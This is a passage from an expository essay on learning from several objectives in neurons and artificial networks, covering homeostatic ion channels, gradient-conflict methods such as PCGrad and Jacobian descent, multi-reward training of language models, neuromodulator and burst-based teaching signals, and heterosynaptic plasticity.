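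The usual test for such shapes finds too many triangles. It compares the data with a shuffled version in which the traits are unrelated, but traits are often related for reasons other than trade-offs between goals, such as common ancestry. If neurons lie far from a predicted boundary, they may not be optimal, or the theorist may have left out a goal. According to *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, it is an open question whether the ion channels of real neurons put them on the boundaries that models predict. Even a genuine triangle could result from evolution rather than learning.

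### Parameters and teaching signals

Having enough parameters means that a solution probably exists, but the learner still has to find it. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, a neuron with three adjustable channels had a single goal at a time, and reached its target firing rate in fewer than 30 rounds of feedback and its target efficiency in about 10. When it had both goals, with the same starting point and rates of adjustment, it reached neither. It did reach both with other rates of adjustment or starting points, so a solution existed.

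The two-weight example can fail in the same way. Both weights start at zero. The first error is 1, because w₁ + w₂ should be 1, and the second is −1, because w₁ − w₂ should be −1. Suppose each step adds a tenth of the first error to w₁, and adds a fifth of the second error to w₁ and a tenth of it to w₂. Either error shrinks to zero if it acts alone. If both act, the errors grow to about 2.8 and −1.6 after ten steps and keep growing, so the weights move away from the solution at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1. If each step instead adds a tenth of the first error to both weights, and adds a tenth of the second error to w₁ and subtracts it from w₂, the weights go straight to the solution.

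So each error has to change the parameters in proportions that suit its own goal. Yang and colleagues conclude that a neuron needs a separate error signal for each property. A single merged signal could change the channels in only one set of proportions. In the example, the two errors initially sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so a learner that used their sum would change nothing, although neither goal was met. The need for separate signals is a problem for theories in which a neuron regulates itself through its overall calcium level alone. But the neuron may have other signals, such as calcium in different parts of the cell, or the ratio of two molecules that indicates its remaining energy.

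Yang and Prescott (2023), in *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, describe another problem with shared signals. If two feedback loops use the same signal but have different set points, each keeps counteracting the other and neither settles, which engineers call wind-up.

In the model in Cannon and Miller's *Stable Control of Firing Rate Mean and Variance by Dual Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2017), a neuron can hold both the average and the variance of its firing rate steady by adjusting two quantities, its excitability and the overall strength of its incoming synapses. Both mechanisms respond to the firing rate, but excitability has a target of 2.5 and the synapses have a target of 3.5. If the input is constant, excitability falls and the synapses strengthen for ever. If the input fluctuates, and the synapses respond to the square of the rate, the neuron settles at an average rate of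 2.5 and a variance of 3.5² − 2.5² = 6, whatever the size of the input and its fluctuations. The two mechanisms get different errors from the same signal, and neither could hold both the average and the variance steady alone. The arrangement works only if the synapses have the higher target.

Some evidence suggests that the two mechanisms do different jobs in the cortex. The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Tuning in on cortical circuit dynamics* describes a study of visual cortex after a loss of input from the eyes, which concluded that neurons have to become more excitable to recover their individual firing rates. *Excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis and bifurcation control in the Wilson-Cowan model of cortical dynamics* reports that in earlier network models, scaling the synapses mattered more for restoring the correlations between neurons.

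Yang and colleagues' conclusion applies to learners that turn each error directly into a fixed pattern of changes. Other learners need only one number, the total loss. In the example, which has two goals and two parameters, the two losses add up to 2w₁² + 2(w₂ − 1)². Changing one weight at a time would slowly bring this total to zero at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1. One broadcast signal is enough because the learner also keeps track of which weight it has just changed.

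More teaching signals can speed up learning, but they can't replace parameters. If the two losses are (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and (w₁ + w₂ + 1)², then even with a perfect error signal for each, one signal will push the sum of the weights up, the other will push it down, and the weights will stop changing where the two cancel out. Learning rules with several teaching signals are therefore useful only if the weights can respond differently to those signals.

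## Learning rules for several objectives

Backpropagation can compute a separate gradient for each loss at each weight, so finding several losses in the brain would not by itself rule it out. Keeping the losses separate takes extra computation, though, and any learning rule needs a way to update a weight when two losses would change it in opposite directions. This also applies to a synapse that receives only a few signals.

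### One backward sweep or many

Suppose a unit in the middle of a network affects two outputs, each with its own loss, A or B. Raising the unit's activity would lower A at a rate of 3 and raise B at a rate of 5. If the computer adds the losses before backpropagating, the unit gets only the combined slope, 5 − 3 = 2, and a single backward pass gives the slope of the total loss for every weight. But the combined slope doesn't show how strongly the losses conflict, since the much more opposed slopes 102 and −100 also add up to 2.

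Computing a separate gradient for each of K losses takes K backward passes, or one pass that carries K numbers for every unit. The result is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each loss and a column for each weight. With ten losses and 7 billion weights, it has 70 billion entries. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared gradients in a language model with about 7 billion weights, using only those of the last layer to save memory.

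Kurin and colleagues trained a network to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of faces. A method that computed a full gradient for each attribute took about 35 times as long as one that added up the losses. On 50 simulated robot tasks, training took about 15 hours with the summed loss and more than a week with each of three methods that handle the tasks' gradients separately.

Quinton and Rey (2024) describe a way to reduce this memory use in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*. They point out that most ways of combining gradients depend only on the length of each gradient and how closely each pair aligns. For ten losses that is 55 numbers, however large the network. Their program computes these numbers without storing the whole Jacobian, uses them to choose a weighting, then runs one ordinary backward sweep on the weighted sum of the losses. In their tests this cut memory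 use by 87 to 93 per cent.

### When gradients conflict

Two losses have conflicting gradients when a small step against one gradient raises the other loss. Suppose loss A has the gradient (1, 0) and loss B has (−2, 1). A learner that steps against their sum, (−1, 1), raises the first weight and lowers the second, so B falls at a rate of 3 but A rises at a rate of 1.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which the mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, finds a direction that lowers both losses whenever there is one. It considers every weighted average of the two gradients and picks the shortest. Here that is 0.7 of A's gradient plus 0.3 of B's, or (0.1, 0.3).

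In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a different remedy, PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. A's gradient becomes (0.2, 0.4), so a step against it no longer affects B. B's gradient becomes (0, 1), so a step against it no longer affects A. The learner then steps against the sum of these new gradients, (0.2, 1.4).

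| Direction the learner steps against | Rate of change of A | Rate of change of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (−1, 1) | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Shortest mixture, (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sum after projection, (0.2, 1.4) | −0.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

The plain sum and the projected sum are equally long, so their rates can be compared directly. Protecting A slows the fall in total loss from a rate of 2 to 1.2. The shortest mixture lowers both losses at the same rate, which can be a drawback when one of them is almost solved. If A's gradient has shrunk to (0.1, 0), the shortest mixture lowers B at a rate of only about 0.002, while projection still lowers it at a rate of 1. Li and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the gradients before mixing them.

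Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when they also differ greatly in size and the slopes change quickly. A step then lowers the dominant loss less than its slope implies and raises the other loss more. They don't regard conflict alone as harmful, because the plain sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss.

With three or more losses, PCGrad can fail to remove the conflict, because removing one gradient's conflict with a second can bring back its conflict with a third. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) also notes that the proof that PCGrad converges covers only two tasks. Quinton and Rey solve the problem of remaining conflict by projecting each gradient onto the set of directions that conflict with none of the losses, then averaging the results. They use the name Jacobian descent for all methods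 that compute one gradient per loss and combine them. They proved that their version approaches the Pareto front when the losses are smooth and bowl-shaped and some further conditions hold.

They tested it by training on 1,024 images from each of six collections, giving each image its own loss. Accuracy on new satellite photographs was 73.0 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent for ordinary averaging, but the difference was less than half a percentage point on the other five collections. The shortest-mixture method did worse than averaging on all six.

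None of these methods consistently beat the plain sum in tests by Kurin and colleagues, who also cite a review that reached a similar conclusion by tuning the weights in the sum. They suggest that comparing gradients sometimes helps because it stops learning early, before the network has learned too many accidental features of its training examples.

With the earlier losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², no step lowers both once w is between −1 and 1. A learner using the shortest mixture or PCGrad with small steps would therefore stop near 1 if it started at 3, and near −1 if it started at −3. A learner that minimised the equally weighted sum would reach 0 from both. In an experiment, a learner that compares gradients could look like a satisficing one, which also stopped in different places from different starts.

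### Language models with several rewards

Engineers who train language models now routinely face this problem. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which other programs score its answers. *GD²PO* (2026) describes a shift from a single score to separate rewards for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and conciseness.

The usual approach is still to add the rewards together. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of the model Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a separately weighted reward based on length to the rewards for quality. GRPO, a common training method, has the model write several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive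 results more likely and the others less likely.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that this calculation can erase the difference between one success and two. Suppose the model writes two answers, each of which can earn a reward of 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the results are −0.71 and 0.71, and they are the same if the other answer earns both. Liu and colleagues instead do the calculation for each reward separately and then add the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer earns both rewards. They report better training in all three areas they tested, namely software tool use, mathematics and programming.

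They also found that weights are an unreliable way to set priorities. If one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model may concentrate on it regardless of the weights. One solution counts the easy reward only when the answer passes a threshold on the hard one. For example, a short answer earns credit for brevity only if it is correct. The model still learns from a single number, but that number is no longer a weighted sum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) instead shifts training towards rewards that the model has not yet mastered. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, compare pairs of answers to recover useful information from answers with conflicting rewards, which earlier methods discarded.

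Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Li and colleagues started from a model that scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training for helpfulness alone gave scores of 9.52 and −11.77, and training for harmlessness alone gave −7.21 and 13.05. Their method, which takes the shortest mixture of rescaled gradients, gave 7.48 and 7.92.

However, in *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found little conflict between the gradients when they trained a different model for the same two qualities. They computed a separate gradient for each reward, which let them compare several ways of combining the gradients.

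| How the gradients were combined | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| PCGrad | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Rebalanced sum | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The gradients never conflicted in either of those runs, so PCGrad had nothing to remove and did no better than the plain sum. The improvement came from reducing the influence of the longer gradient when the two agreed. Rewards that conflict at the end of training may agree at the start, just as both of the one-weight losses fall as w decreases from 3 to 1. Agreement between two teaching signals in an animal that is still learning is therefore weak evidence that they serve the same goal.

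### Several chemical signals

A synapse can't consult a table of gradients. One way for it to learn from several goals is an extension of the three-factor rule, in which the change depends on the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and a chemical signal such as dopamine. When both neurons are active, they leave an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that lets the synapse respond to a signal that arrives later. With several such chemicals, called neuromodulators, the change in a synapse's weight is

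Δw = η × e × (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c_K M_K)

Here η is a small constant that sets the learning speed, e is the eligibility trace, and M₁ to M_K are the levels of the K chemicals. The sensitivities c₁ to c_K depend on the receiving neuron's receptors and can be positive, negative or zero. Every quantity in the formula is available at the synapse.

Two chemicals, one for each error, are enough to meet the earlier pair of goals, w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = −1, if w₁ responds positively to both chemicals and w₂ responds positively to the first and negatively to the second.

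The number of chemicals limits how the synapses can change at any one moment. If the traces and sensitivities are fixed, the levels of the K chemicals determine the whole update, so a million synapses that receive two broadcast chemicals can change only in combinations of two patterns. Two synapses with the same sensitivities and equal traces always change by the same amount, even if one should strengthen and the other weaken. Over many trials the traces vary, so the updates can add up to other patterns. This is how a single reward signal can train many synapses, although slowly.

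The dendritic recordings in mice are hard to explain with broadcast chemicals alone. Neighbouring neurons received opposite signals, and the experimenters had assigned each neuron's role at random, so evolution could not have given the neurons suitable receptors in advance.

Real chemical signals may be more specific than this, because their levels can differ between places. *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning* models the striatum with two signals. In the model, dopamine reaches the whole striatum, while a brief pause in acetylcholine release occurs only in the channel that carried out the action. The pause confines learning to that channel, so rewarding one action doesn't alter the synapses for another.

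*Deep learning frameworks for modeling how neural circuits learn* (Liu, 2024) describes a rule, first proposed in 2021, that gives cortical cells a larger part in spreading the signals. The rule came from data on gene activity. In 2019, *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* reported evidence that cortical neurons signal to one another extensively with small proteins called neuropeptides, as well as through synapses.

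The model network has six types of neuron. A dopamine-like error signal reaches only the types that produce the network's output. Excitatory and inhibitory cells also release local chemicals in amounts that depend on their activity, and the cells that receive them respond according to their type. Through these chemicals, a neuron that doesn't receive the error signal can get some information about its effect on neurons that do.

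Liu compared this with a rule called e-prop, which uses only the eligibility trace and the error signal from outside. The added chemicals improved learning in three simulated tasks: producing a pattern over time, comparing two cues separated by a delay, and accumulating evidence. They also brought the weight changes closer to the true gradient. The benefit was smaller, but still present, when the local chemicals reached every cell at full strength.

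*Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* (Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model in which the error signal spreads through the surrounding tissue, so neurons with no direct feedback learn from its local concentration. This also improved learning on three benchmark tasks.

In both models, the extra signals help the network learn a single task. The same chemistry could serve several goals if a different chemical carried the error for each, but the simulations don't test this. The many neuromodulators and receptor types in cortex are therefore compatible with one loss or several.

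### Bursts and single spikes

The pattern of a neuron's spikes could also carry a teaching signal specific to that neuron. In 2021 Alexandre Payeur, Richard Naud and colleagues proposed that cortical neurons send two messages along the same fibre. A neuron can fire a single spike or a burst of several in quick succession. If each single spike or burst counts as one event, the number of events can carry information about the input, while the share of events that are bursts carries an error signal. Feedback to the apical dendrites changes that share.

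A simplified version of their learning rule is

Δw = η × (sender's activity) × (bursts − usual share of bursts × events)

Suppose a neuron usually bursts in 20 per cent of its events. In one second, 4 of its 10 events are bursts. The last term is 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, so its active input synapses strengthen. If only 1 of the 10 events is a burst, the term is −1 and they weaken. The neuron produces 10 events in both cases, so feedback can control whether the synapses strengthen or weaken without changing the signal about the input.

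Other neurons can separate the two messages because some synapses respond less to each successive spike in a burst, so that a burst affects them much like a single spike, while others respond more strongly to each successive spike. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* suggested in 2017 that a type of inhibitory neuron particularly sensitive to bursts might help calculate credit signals in the cortex.

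The share of bursts is only one number for each neuron. If feedback arrives from two losses, the dendrite adds the signals, just as the single backward sweep added 5 and −3 to get 2. The neuron can learn from a weighted sum, but it can't detect a conflict. Keeping the losses separate would require another signal, such as a neuromodulator, or learning from each loss at a different time.

In some experiments, bursts already seem to work together with a neuromodulator. *Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity* found that synapses strengthened if the receiving neuron fired bursts in the presence of dopamine some time after the synapses had been active. The study's model multiplies the eligibility trace, the dopamine level and the amount of bursting, so a synapse strengthens only if all three are present. This limits strengthening to neurons that burst,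 whereas dopamine alone would strengthen every synapse with a trace.

*Thalamocortical bursts encode reward contingencies and drive associative learning* reports a link between behaviour and bursts in the pathway from the thalamus to the cortex. This supports the idea that bursts can instruct learning, but not yet the more specific claim that the proportion of bursts in each cortical neuron's activity represents that neuron's error.

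A neuron that burst at every event could not signal an increase, so something has to keep bursting within a useful range. *Self-organization of a doubly asynchronous irregular network state for spikes and bursts* models a rule for the inhibitory synapses on the dendrites. Each synapse changes in proportion to the activity of the neuron sending the signal, multiplied by the difference between recent bursting and a target, so inhibition strengthens when there is too much bursting and weakens when there is too little. If both rules ran in the same neuron, it would have one goal for its output and another for its own rate of bursting, and the goals would mostly affect different synapses.

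### A loss for each area

If each brain area reduces its own loss, as Marblestone and colleagues suggest, errors need to travel only within that area, perhaps through a few layers by something like backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 Forward-Forward algorithm goes further by giving each layer of an artificial network its own score. The layer learns to make the score high for real examples and low for false ones, so no error has to travel back from the layers above.

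The two-weight network shows how one area's goal can harm another's, the drawback that Bredenberg and Savin saw in this idea. Suppose u and v belong to different areas. The area with v reduces the output error, (y − 4)², and the area with u reduces only the energy it uses, h². With an input of 1, h equals u, so u shrinks towards zero and v has to grow without limit to keep the output at 4. If the loss for u is instead (h − 1)², u settles at 1, v settles at 4, and both losses reach zero without any error signal passing from v's area to u's. Local losses therefore work well when each area's goal preserves what the later areas need.

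An area may also need a signal for when to learn. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) describes a circuit that could provide one. Some inhibitory neurons respond to reinforcement and attention, and mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons that normally suppress the apical dendrites. When the first group fires, the dendrites can respond to feedback and their synapses can change. If this happened in different areas at different times, the signal could determine which loss the brain was reducing without specifying how any synapse should change.

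### Learning from a second input

Each of these rules uses a particular kind of teaching signal, but Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, argue that almost any second input to a neuron could serve as one. In heterosynaptic plasticity, the change at one synapse depends on activity that arrives through others. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum are an example, because they receive sensory information through one set of fibres and learning or error signals through another.

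Suppose an ordinary input x reaches a neuron through a synapse of strength w and produces activity a = wx. At another time, a learning input z arrives through a synapse of strength q and produces activity b = qz. The two synapses change by

Δw = ηbx − γw and Δq = ηaz − γq

Each synapse changes in proportion to its own input and the activity that the other synapse produced, and both synapses decay at a small rate γ. The calculation uses only information available within the neuron.

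Ziyin and colleagues prove that once either kind of synapse stops changing, the activity from the learning input equals the gradient multiplied by a matrix and a number φ. Changes in the neuron's other synapses then reduce the loss if φ is negative and increase it if φ is positive. The result also requires φ to have the same sign throughout the network.

The two-weight network shows why the signs must agree. At u = 2 and v = 3, both weights should fall. Learning signals of −2 for the output and −3 for the middle unit change v in proportion to −4 and u in proportion to −3, which lowers the loss. If the middle unit's signal is +3 instead, u rises. Multiplying each weight's change by the slope of the loss for that weight and adding the products gives 8 × (−4) + 12 × 3 = 4, so the loss rises.

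For a single neuron, the first condition rules out very little, since any number other than zero is some positive or negative multiple of the slope. The theory's more substantial claims are that one φ fits a whole group of neurons and that the signs come to agree. The main evidence for these claims comes from simulations. Ziyin and colleagues trained 100 networks with four middle layers, each with a random 70 per cent of the possible connections, and found that learning along the gradient emerged. The rule also trained networks whose units responded in coarse steps. Ordinary gradient descent trains only the last layer of such a network, because the slope of a step is zero almost everywhere.

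The theory also allows for some rewiring. Ziyin and colleagues gave a network pictures through one channel and noise through another, then swapped the channels. An early swap did no lasting harm, but a late one lowered performance, which resembles critical periods in animal development.

The matrix in their result makes the rule close to natural gradient descent, which the earlier proof showed is compatible with one loss or many. The theory assumes a single loss, and a second would need either another learning input or a different time to use the same one. If the theory is right, brains could have acquired gradient learning many times, in circuits with quite different wiring, so we could infer little about one area's learning rule from another's.

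### Losses, rules and scale

There are working examples of one loss and of several losses, both with backpropagation and with other rules.

| | Backpropagation | Another rule |
|---|---|---|
| One loss | A network that learns to sort photographs from their labels | A network that learns to recognise handwritten digits by feedback alignment |
| Several losses | A language model with a separate gradient for helpfulness and for harmlessness | A model neuron that adjusts its ion channels with a separate error signal for each property |

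Fixing the weights of the two rewards in advance would move the language model up a row without changing its learning algorithm.

The methods in the left-hand column are much better proven on large networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) reviewed many families of networks and found that the largest systems still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. Networks now compute in much more varied ways, and some communicate with spikes as neurons do, but training methods have changed much less.

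Some alternatives come close to backpropagation on smaller problems. One copies the signs of the forward connections, but not their strengths, into the feedback pathway. Etter reports that it approached the accuracy of backpropagation in some tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Improved versions of target propagation, which uses target activities instead of errors, have also classified images almost as accurately as backpropagation in networks of the same design.

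Al Mubasher and Awad attribute part of the gap to hardware. The chips engineers use to train networks are best at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which suits backpropagation. Local rules that update a few synapses at a time, whenever spikes arrive, run inefficiently on them. The brain doesn't run on this hardware, so backpropagation's success at scale is weaker evidence about biology than it may seem.
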